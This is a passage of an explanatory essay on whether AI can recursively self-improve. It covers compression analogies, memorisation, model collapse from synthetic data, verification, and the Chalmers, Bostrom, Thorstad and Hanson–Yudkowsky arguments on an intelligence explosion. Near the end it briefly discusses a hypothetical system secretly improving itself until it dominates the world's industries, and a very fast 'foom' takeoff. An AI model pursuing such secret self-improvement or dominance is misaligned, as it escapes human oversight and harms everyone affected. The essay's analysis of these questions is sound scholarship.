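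Other experiments give lower rates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, based on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. The models in the 3.6-bit experiment had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the result to a model more than a thousand times larger is an extrapolation. But the rate would have to be more than a hundred times higher for Olmo 3 to hold its training text.

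Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real text. Once there was more text than a model could hold, it memorised less about individual passages and became better at predicting passages it had never seen. One explanation they mention is that a model without room for separate passages has to store what the passages have in common. They also tested whether the models would continue passages word for word when given the first 32 tokens. With enough training data, the models did this about as often for new passages as for passages from the training set, so memorisation no longer explained the exact matches. However, the researchers had carefully removed duplicates from the training data. A model trained on thousands of copies of a famous speech can still memorise it, contrary to Chiang's claim that exact sequences are gone.

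Olmo's test results show a similar difference between facts and methods. OLMo 2 scored 49.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 37.2% on PopQA, a quiz with many questions about little-known people and works. The latest version, Olmo 3.1 Think, is the same size. Its MATH score almost doubled to 96.2%, while its PopQA score fell to 30.9%. Chiang's analogy describes the quiz results well but gives no reason to expect the results in mathematics.

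### What does training throw away?

A week after Chiang's essay, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied in a blog post, *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). A JPEG program tries to recreate one particular picture, but a chatbot explaining a topic doesn't need to recreate the Wikipedia article about it, because many other articles would be just as good. Fortnow therefore compares training to making frozen orange-juice concentrate. Training removes the randomness from human writing, as a manufacturer removes water from juice, and the chatbot adds fresh randomness when it writes.

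He makes this precise with Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose that a short program p describes a whole set of acceptable articles, that the set has m members, and that x is a typical one. Then

|p| + log₂(m) ≈ K(x),

where |p| is the length of the program. If there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ acceptable articles, it takes 1,000 bits to specify the one that Wikipedia happens to contain, and a reader who merely wants a good article can do without them. The program p is the concentrate. Fortnow's division matches the one between a language model and the bits that correct its guesses.

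A reader of the blog objected that Chiang's analogy still works if the "original picture" is the knowledge in the text and not its exact wording. The objection is fair, and facts are a problem for Fortnow's version too. It rarely matters which of two synonyms a writer chose, but it matters whether a room measures 14 or 21 square metres. A model that has lost both details will fill in plausible ones, and the room size will often be wrong. Fortnow expects such mistakes because no algorithm can find the ideal program p in every case, and a usable algorithm must also run in a reasonable time.

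Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, accept that training is lossy compression but argue that it mainly discards what is irrelevant to prediction. They tracked a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 through training and estimated how much information its internal representations of a passage carried about the words already read and the words to come. At first the representations gained information about the coming words. Later they lost information about the earlier words that was not useful for prediction. Across six families of models, those that compressed closer to the theoretical optimum did better on benchmarks. The benchmark result is only a correlation, and the study concerns how models represent the passage they are processing, not which documents they remember. Still, it suggests that a language model can lose information and perform better, whereas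 losing information only makes a JPEG worse.

Delétang and colleagues also tested Chinchilla on data quite unlike its training text, which consisted mainly of websites, books and code. It compressed pieces of photographs to 48.0% of their size and recorded speech to 21.0%. (The paper's abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%.) PNG, a format designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for sound, reached 30.3%. A small model trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of both kinds of data. Chinchilla used patterns in the earlier part of each 2,048-byte piece to predict the rest, and had almost certainly not stored the photographs or recordings.

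These figures leave out the size of the model. With Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes included, the compressed gigabyte would be about 140 times larger than the original, so the model would be impractical for saving disk space. The result is still hard to explain if a model contains only a summary of its training text. Part of what Chinchilla learned from text was a way of finding patterns that also worked on pictures and sound.

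### Can a compressed copy exceed its source?

The argument from compression to a limit on self-improvement can be set out in four steps:

1. A language model is a lossy copy of human writing.
2. A copy holds no more information than its original.
3. A model therefore cannot know or do anything that goes beyond human writing.
4. It therefore cannot do the original research needed to design better models.

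(Nathan Lambert's phrase "lossy self-improvement" refers to friction in research, and has nothing to do with this argument.)

The second step has a mathematical basis, the data processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X a text about it, and Y anything that a computer produces from X alone. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a camera did not capture a face, no editing of the photograph will reveal it. But the third step does not follow without further premises. The argument has to assume that human writing represents a single level of ability, that readers already have access to everything a text implies, and that a model learns from nothing except text.

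Human writing comes from millions of people who are right about different things, so it does not represent a single level of ability. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. The improvement depended on the model favouring the moves it rated most probable, instead of choosing moves in proportion to their probability. Favouring probable moves helps because players make different mistakes but agree more often on good moves.

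*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with invented facts. The researchers simulated 100 experts, each of whom was right about 20% of the facts and wrong at random about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the correct answer, while the other 80 were spread across different wrong answers. When the model instead chose answers in proportion to their probability, it did little better than a single expert.

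If the experts all share a misconception, a majority vote only repeats it. A model can still do better than any one of them if people write mostly about what they know, since the best-informed then supply most of the text on each topic. It may also combine facts from different people. If one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows who governs that town, a model trained on text from both may be able to link the two facts, although neither expert could. In these ways a model can outperform any individual author, but it is still limited to what the authors know between them.

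Readers also don't have access to everything a text implies. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the data processing inequality treats anything that follows from a text as already known. Someone with unlimited computing power would immediately know that the prime factors of 10,403 are 101 and 103, and would know the best chess move in every position from the rules alone. Everyone else has to work these out. AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go, and surpassed all human players, yet by the standard measures of information it had learned almost nothing. Computation can create information under the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, "epiplexity", which measures the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

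Predicting a text can require more than writing it did. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a murder mystery that eventually names the criminal. To predict the name, a model has to work out from the clues who did it, whereas the author may have chosen a murderer first and then added the clues. In one of their experiments, a program generated sequences of symbols from tables of probabilities, and the training data included the sequences but only part of each table. The model learned to estimate the missing part from the sequence, although the program that generated the data made no such estimates. The experiments used toy problems, and the researchers warn that structure learned this way may not help with a particular task.

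The remaining assumption, that models learn only from text, was true of GPT-3 but not of current models, which also learn by trial and error on tasks that a computer can check automatically and with little computation. The results of these checks give the model new information, and the formula for code length gives the amount. If a model succeeds half the time, each result provides one bit. If it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, a success provides 10 bits, but the average is only about 0.01 bits per attempt. A model therefore learns very little by trial and error from problems that are far too hard for it.

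Olmo 3.1 Think, which had an extended period of such training, scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. OLMo 2 scored 0.9%. Ettinger and colleagues report that trial and error contributed to the improvement, though some of it came from training on worked solutions written by other models. Chiang's example of GPT-3 failing to carry the 1 is out of date, because Olmo 3.1 Think writes out its working before it answers and can solve problems much harder than five-digit addition.

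Checking is useful even without further training. If a model has a 1% chance of writing a correct proof of some theorem, 500 independent attempts give it a 99% chance of producing at least one, and a proof-checking program can identify it. Most of the attempts may be as unreliable as Chiang would expect, but the checker discards the incorrect ones. AI systems have proved theorems that no human had proved, which they could not have done by rephrasing the Web. Developers can also add the successful proofs to the next model's training data.

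Proof checkers and chess rules only reveal consequences of what people already know. Experiments add information, even by the strict standard of the data processing inequality, because they take new measurements of the world. Nobody could have learned from the faulty photocopy that the second room was 21.11 square metres, but anyone could have measured the room with a tape measure. AI research depends heavily on experiments. An AI system that trains a small model with a new method and measures the result obtains a fact that nobody had written down.

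The argument does hold for a model that only rewrites what it has read, without checks or new data. Chiang compares this to repeatedly saving a JPEG, which makes the image worse each time. He predicted that OpenAI would try to keep ChatGPT's output out of GPT-4's training data, and wrote that if models began producing text as good as their input, the analogy would "no longer be applicable". By 2025, model-generated data made up more than half of the 100 billion tokens in the second stage of Olmo 3's training.

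## Do models get worse when they learn from the output of models?

In a 2023 essay, Chiang compared training a model on another model's output to making a photocopy of a photocopy. He proposed judging a model by whether a company would use its text to train the next one. If ChatGPT's output was not good enough to train GPT-4, he wrote, it was probably not good enough for people either. He suspected that passing this test would take a major breakthrough. Whether model output is good enough for training matters for self-improvement because AI systems that build their successors with little human help would have to rely heavily on data they produce themselves.

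Companies now train models on text that models produced, as the developers of Olmo 3 did. Vintage Data's *Synthetic pretraining*, a 2026 blog post, describes how developers first used synthetic data (training data that a model produces) in the later stages of training, where they lacked examples of instructions and conversations. They are now starting to use it in the main stage too, in collections approaching a trillion tokens. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, reports that web documents rewritten by a language model gave better results than the best public data sets. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in that result, but the general trend is clear, and by Chiang's own test his analogy has failed.

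However, little of this text is raw output. Developers have models rewrite human documents, or they discard bad output before training. Experiments with raw output turned out much as Chiang expected.

### Nine generations of Wikipedia

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, published in Nature as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took a small language model from Meta and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this generated text, which was as large as the original collection. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

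They measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means a model predicts the next token about as well as if it had to guess among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had reduced the perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text then raised it by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, the increase was minor.

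Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture, but the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Shumailov and colleagues called this loss of accuracy and variety "model collapse".

The experiment's design made a decline likely, because nobody checked the output and the researchers generated it by searching for highly probable continuations, which removes variety from the start. Penalising repeated phrases did not help, and it roughly doubled the perplexity.

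### Why rare cases vanish first

Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences and a certain fact appears, on average, in one sentence out of 1,000. The chance that none of the sentences contains it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a fact that appears in one sentence out of 100, that chance is only about 1 in 23,000. If the next model simply copies the frequencies in those sentences, it gives a missing fact a probability of zero, so the fact can never return. Common facts make up more of the output, and after enough models have been trained this way, each on the output of the last, only one fact remains.

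Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, gives a formula for this loss. Let V be the chance that two random draws from the model differ. If each model copies the frequencies in N draws from the last one, then on average

V(next) = (1 − 1/N) × V(now).

The same thing happens to a bell curve. Draw 100 numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Calculate the mean and variance of these numbers, draw 100 new numbers from the bell curve that has this mean and variance, and repeat. The mean of a sample lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does, so the calculated variance is slightly too small, on average by 1/100. The expected variance after k rounds is therefore

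(1 − 1/100)ᵏ.

After 100 rounds it is about 37% of the original, and after 500 rounds it is less than 1%.

Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100. The correction keeps the average variance over many repetitions at 1, but the variance in most chains still shrinks. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. After 100 rounds, a typical chain has about 36% of its variance left, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average up. Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with the correction, the variance eventually falls to zero with probability 1.

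Variance shrinks more slowly when the sample is larger. With a million numbers per round instead of 100, a hundred rounds remove only about 0.01% of the expected variance. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so this effect is unlikely to erase common knowledge, but a village mentioned only three times in all the training text could soon disappear.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how much data would prevent collapse. For the bell curve, making the sample grow fast enough from round to round prevents it. If successive rounds use 100, 400, 900, 1,600 numbers and so on, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original.

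### Keeping the old data

In the main Wikipedia experiment, each new collection of text replaced the previous one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the new text to everything already collected. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "original" data was synthetic. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size.

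The models' prediction errors grew with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the stories. The larger amount of text was only part of the reason. In a further test, the researchers replaced the old stories with an ever larger amount of purely synthetic text, and the models still got worse, though more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy examples. Let E be the error of the first model, which learns from real data. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that if each round replaces the data, the expected error after n rounds is E × n. If the data accumulate, it is

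E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64 E. By round n, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data. Its noise therefore shifts the result by only 1/n as much, and contributes 1/n² as much to the squared error.

| Rounds | Error if new data replace old | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × E | 1 × E |
| 2 | 2 × E | 1.25 × E |
| 10 | 10 × E | 1.55 × E |
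| 100 | 100 × E | 1.63 × E |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to other statistical models. However, accumulation did not work perfectly in every experiment. Image models trained on photographs of faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper on introspection is pessimistic about self-improvement, cite a finding by Dohmatob's group that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the results on accumulation because Dohmatob's group and Gerstgrasser's use "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean errors that grow without limit, whereas a model's error can be stable even if more data doesn't reduce it. An intelligence explosion would require the error to fall, but in the table, the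 error with accumulated data is never lower than at the start.

### Can a closed loop improve?

Zenil's paper argues that self-training has no tendency towards improvement. If a model with probabilities Q wrote the training text, training its successor, with probabilities R, means minimising

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

The first term depends only on the old model, and the second measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones. The total is lowest when R = Q. Perfect training would therefore reproduce the old model, and any imperfection would add errors.

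The first version of the paper made a stronger claim. It argued that collapse is inevitable if the share of outside information in training falls towards zero, as Zenil thought it would in an increasingly autonomous system. A revised version contains a counterexample. Suppose that outside data make up 1/2 of the first round's training, 1/3 of the second's, 1/4 of the third's, and so on. The share approaches zero, but the remaining difference between the model and the outside data is

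1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … ,

which comes to only 1% after 99 rounds. If the shares fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of the difference always remains. The total amount of outside influence over all rounds therefore matters more than the latest share. The revision also gives up the claim that generative models cannot produce truly new knowledge.

A model can also improve a little by training on its own predictions, without any outside information. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) mentions earlier results in which this happened under suitable conditions. One reason is that the retraining can smooth out accidental patterns that the first model learned from too few examples. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe an analysis in which repeated smoothing eventually removes the real patterns too, until every prediction is zero. Smoothing is therefore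 a limited correction that could not drive continuing improvement.

### What an outside check adds

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of programming problems. A successor that copies all its answers will also be right about 30% of the time. If the developer keeps only the answers that pass a test suite, the successor learns from correct answers alone. The tests identify which answers were right, which copying cannot do. A proof checker or the final result of a game can serve the same purpose.

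Zenil accepts that systems with such checks can improve, because the rules remain outside the model even when the model generates all the data. In an experiment for the revised paper, a program had to identify 48 hidden rules that each generated a string of 0s and 1s. It saw the first eight digits of each string and then added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds.

- When the program added its own predictions, it correctly predicted 53.8% of later digits, hardly better than tossing a coin, and identified one rule.
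- When it received a true digit from a random position each round, it reached 99.0% and identified 42 rules.
- When it could ask for the digit it was least certain about, it reached 100% and identified all 48.

The program was bound to do better when given true digits. Most real checks reveal less, since a failed test does not supply the right answer. The more useful finding is that the program's chosen rule agreed perfectly with its accumulated evidence in all three cases, so this agreement gave no sign that the rule was wrong.

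In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), Yi, Liu and colleagues tested filtering on images of handwritten digits. They trained a small image model on 500 real examples and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits deteriorated without a filter, but when a separate verifier rejected poor images, they became sharp and looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

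Their mathematical analysis, again for linear regression, shows that in the long run the model converges on whatever the verifier treats as correct, so early gains level off or even reverse if the verifier is biased. In the programming example, suppose that 30% of answers are right and another 7% are wrong in a way that the tests miss. The developer then keeps 30 right answers for every 7 wrong ones, and the successor is right 81% of the time. The undetected mistakes have grown from 7% of the answers to 19%, and filtering again with the same tests removes none of them, because every remaining answer passes.

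A model's evaluation of its own work is usually a poor substitute for an outside check. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, reports that models can make their answers worse when they revise them without outside evidence. Absolute Zero, among the more successful systems in the survey, generates its own reasoning problems and checks the solutions by running code. Zhang and colleagues point out that even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own program, relies on outside benchmarks to evaluate the changes.

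Developers routinely use checks of this kind. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* gives the example of fixing a bug in a software project. A model proposes a fix, and the developer runs the project's existing tests along with new ones the model has written for that bug, since writing a test is usually easier than fixing the problem. The article calls this approach a cornerstone of the later stages of training. It also warns that developers tend to generate data resembling the benchmarks they use, so some models score well on those benchmarks but disappoint in ordinary use.

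### How much progress has come from better data?

In 2026, Princeton student Jerry Han and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tried to measure how much data contributes to pretraining progress, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models on different combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale they tried, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12. The newer model recipes cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

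The improvement came mainly from selection. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection started from a much larger part of the Web, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model's performance. This program is an outside check too, because it learned from measured results.

The study did not test synthetic data, though supporters of an intelligence explosion sometimes treat the study as evidence for it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, attributes the gains to better filtering and "better methods for coming up with synthetic data". Han and Patel list the effectiveness of synthetic data as an open question. They also warn that better filtering of a fixed stock of text can bring only limited gains, and that it may matter less for large models, which have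 room for more text of mediocre quality.

Synthetic text may help even when it contains no new facts. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) points out that ordinary training concentrates on patterns within each document and misses links between documents, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. Synthetic documents could make those links easier to learn. This would help models learn more from existing human knowledge, but it would not extend that knowledge as an experiment does.

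### When does the objection hold?

Models are likely to get steadily worse if each generation learns only from the previous one's output, nobody filters that output, and the amount of data does not grow quickly. Keeping the original data prevents most of the decline. Lasting improvement requires something more, such as new measurements or a reliable check.

AI companies can avoid the worst case by storing old data and testing new data, but the Web is harder to control. Shumailov and colleagues expected an advantage for developers who had collected text before AI-generated pages became common, because nobody can reliably identify such pages on a large scale. The objection also remains fairly strong in subjects where checking an answer is slow or a matter of judgement, including much of history and philosophy.

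Finally, Zenil argues that a system that becomes better at everything must also improve the way it checks its work. The rules of chess never need to change, but in an unfamiliar field the system must work out how to judge results, including what to measure and which experiments would expose a mistake. If it writes those tests itself, they may share its blind spots, and further training will then reinforce the mistakes they miss.

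## Do the classic arguments for an explosion support it?

An AI system that can make discoveries and check them might still improve at a steady pace, or improve rapidly for a while and then stall. An intelligence explosion requires a long series of gains, each leading to further gains that are at least as large or come sooner. I. J. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine, but he gave no argument that the gains would keep up. Two philosophers later tried to supply one.

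### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, broke Good's reasoning into premises so that critics would have to say which one they rejected. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. Superintelligence, or "AI++", exceeds the cleverest person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The argument has three premises:

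1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems "from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems", such as a war, a shortage of resources, or a decision by people or machines not to go ahead.

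Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that engineers could eventually simulate a human brain, and that designers with foresight should be able to produce what evolution produced without it. He supported the second by arguing that people can usually improve a technology once they have it. These arguments matter less now because developers have reached human level in many fields through machine learning, one of the methods Chalmers expected people to be able to extend, and have kept extending it.

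The third premise describes the explosion. If the first AI+ exceeds its makers by a certain margin, it may be able to design a successor that exceeds it by at least the same margin, and so on until the series reaches AI++. This requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence, or at least in some kind of intelligence, "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". If every system is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th in the series is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gain starts at 10% and halves with each system, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

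Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some type of AI system and for perhaps a hundred steps. It could concern programming ability rather than general intelligence, if better programmers can create still better ones and other abilities improve along with programming.

He defends the thesis briefly, suggesting that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's ability by more than 10%. He thinks a fairly small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from average people, who would have designed "nothing of importance". He concedes that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of their kind, but thinks a lack of motivation is more likely to prevent an explosion.

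A symposium on the paper produced 26 articles, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller gains approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions required every gain to reach a fixed minimum size. That meets the formal objection but doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to build such a series of machines, and Chalmers accepted that critics could still question whether anyone will. He had no "knockdown argument" for superintelligence, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the prospects for a full explosion might largely depend on it.

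He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, a "superteacher" teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Almost nobody would believe this, because a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains limit what pupils can learn. AI design may well be different, but showing this requires facts about AI design that Good's reasoning does not include.

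Even if all three premises are true, an intelligence explosion need not happen. Growing a hundredfold in 30 years requires doubling only every four and a half years, and the doubling time need not shrink. To argue for greater speed, Chalmers must also assume that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware. He also counts a shortage of resources as a defeater, so someone who expects scarce chips or electricity to stop the process can accept his whole argument.

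### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a more explicit model of speed. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the central formula as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the quality-adjusted effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the effort that a given gain requires. As the guide notes, the formula is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies how the two quantities will change.

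Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise steeply after "the crossover", the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. The guide uses Google's search engine to illustrate how far an ordinary product is from that point. Suppose Google makes searching 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. The improvement saves 0.05% of their time, so they produce the next improvement only about 1.0005 times as fast.

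Bostrom thought recalcitrance might stay low because developers could buy more hardware, one last insight might complete an almost finished system, and a new human-level system could quickly read the whole internet. A comment under the guide objected that developers would probably have used up the hardware and the text on the way to human level. This is largely what happened with text. Developers trained language models on much of the Web long before the models could do research, so the one-off gain from reading it is no longer available.

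Bostrom concluded that the passage from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, and not decades. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports the results of one version of the model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if the human designers contribute a constant effort of 1, the system adds effort equal to its own intelligence I, which also starts at 1, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I. The rate of improvement is then

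k × (1 + I) × I,

where k is the value at which the designers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. The table keeps everything else the same and changes only the recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | 2,100 years |

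After six months, the three systems would be 1.7, 1.5 and 1.4 times as intelligent as at the start, so it would be hard to tell from early progress which path each was on. Whether an explosion occurs depends almost entirely on the assumption about recalcitrance.

Bostrom based the assumption in the first row on history. He supposed that designers had doubled the capacity of their systems every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) combined with better software, and that their effort had stayed about constant. If the same effort produces twice the gain each time, recalcitrance halves with every doubling.

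### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad argues against the claim that AI systems able to improve themselves will soon be "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than an ordinary person. This "singularity hypothesis" requires their general intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it causes a fundamental break in human history. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, and disputes only the sustained, accelerating growth.

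His first reason is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and the claim that growth will be this fast is extraordinary. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Even with a doubling every two years, it takes 20 years. Fast growth also tends not to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 paper calculated that if the pattern continued, the population would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

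Second, good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty as humans, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, not from who works on them.

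This is a good reason to expect each researcher to achieve less over time, but researchers together can still achieve more each year if their number grows fast enough. Chip companies kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by spending far more on research, even though that research became 18 times less productive. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would supply the extra researchers. As Thorstad acknowledges, many models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

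The third reason is bottlenecks, where one slow step holds back everything else. The fourth is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips, for instance, are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Physical limits mean that growth will end, but it could end well above the human level. Chalmers had argued that evolution was unlikely to have stopped close to the maximum possible intelligence, and Thorstad gives no evidence that it did.

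Finally, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

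Thorstad finds that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom answers these reasons for doubt. Chalmers's comparison with Turing concerns a single moment at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains continue over many generations. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and the computers he designed could not design anything.

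When Thorstad quotes the proportionality thesis, he leaves out the words "or increases of a certain sort", which allow Chalmers to limit the thesis to particular kinds of improvement. Restoring those words does not fix Chalmers's argument, because even the restricted thesis has to hold for dozens of steps and Chalmers offers evidence about only one.

Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance into three groups. Some, such as better hardware and larger data sets, are plausible improvements that need not lead to an explosion. Others, such as the discovery of a last missing insight, only restate the hope that one will happen. The third is the appeal to Moore's law. Thorstad argues that it gets the history wrong, because the effort put into chips was not constant, and that computing capacity is not the same as intelligence.

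### Which scale of intelligence?

Thorstad goes too far in concluding that the recalcitrance of hardware gains has increased. In Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit, not for one more doubling. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose about 18-fold while transistor counts grew roughly three-million-fold, so the effort needed to add one more transistor to a chip fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Hardware recalcitrance fell steeply, as Bostrom supposed, though not quite as steeply as it would have if research effort had stayed constant.

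Thorstad's conclusion follows if every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of intelligence. In that case, a unit of intelligence took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, so recalcitrance rose. The disagreement about history therefore depends on his last reason for doubt and the scale people use to measure intelligence.

Chalmers had noticed this problem. He wrote that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. The choice of measure can be arbitrary, as it is in chess. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly as computing power has grown exponentially. But a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 to about 100 to 1, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on a related argument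 from diminishing returns to computing, argues more generally that small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionately large effects.

Thorstad suggests in a footnote that researchers might measure intelligence with François Chollet's ARC puzzles. The best models now score close to 100% on the first version, but researchers cannot use a test with a maximum score to tell exponential growth from linear growth.

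Recent forecasts mostly avoid the problem by measuring something else. Chan and colleagues' 2026 projection of nine doublings in about 17 months closely resembles Bostrom's thousandfold growth in 18, but it tracks training efficiency, which researchers can measure. Chan and colleagues also used research data to estimate the strength of the feedback, which Bostrom assumed. Their estimates are still too uncertain to rule out a slowdown. Thorstad's last objection also still applies in a new form, because nobody knows how much ability each doubling of efficiency will add.

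### Hanson's case for many small gains

The economist Robin Hanson objected to a different part of the story, the idea that a single system could race ahead of the rest of the world. He debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the exchange, together with a summary by Kaj Sotala. ("Foom" is their word for a very fast takeoff.)

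Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that wants money from investors. It has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another and plans to keep improving them in secret until it can dominate most of the world's industries. Most investors would be sceptical, and Hanson wondered why a self-improving AI should be more believable.

Hanson's real example of an UberTool was the project of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of almost everyone else. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights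 that usually accumulate from a large community", which no small team can supply.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better improves the team by 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half, the same change improves the team by 25%. A better text editor saves some typing but does not help anyone think of a good argument, whereas an AI that improves its own thinking improves what contributes most to its performance.

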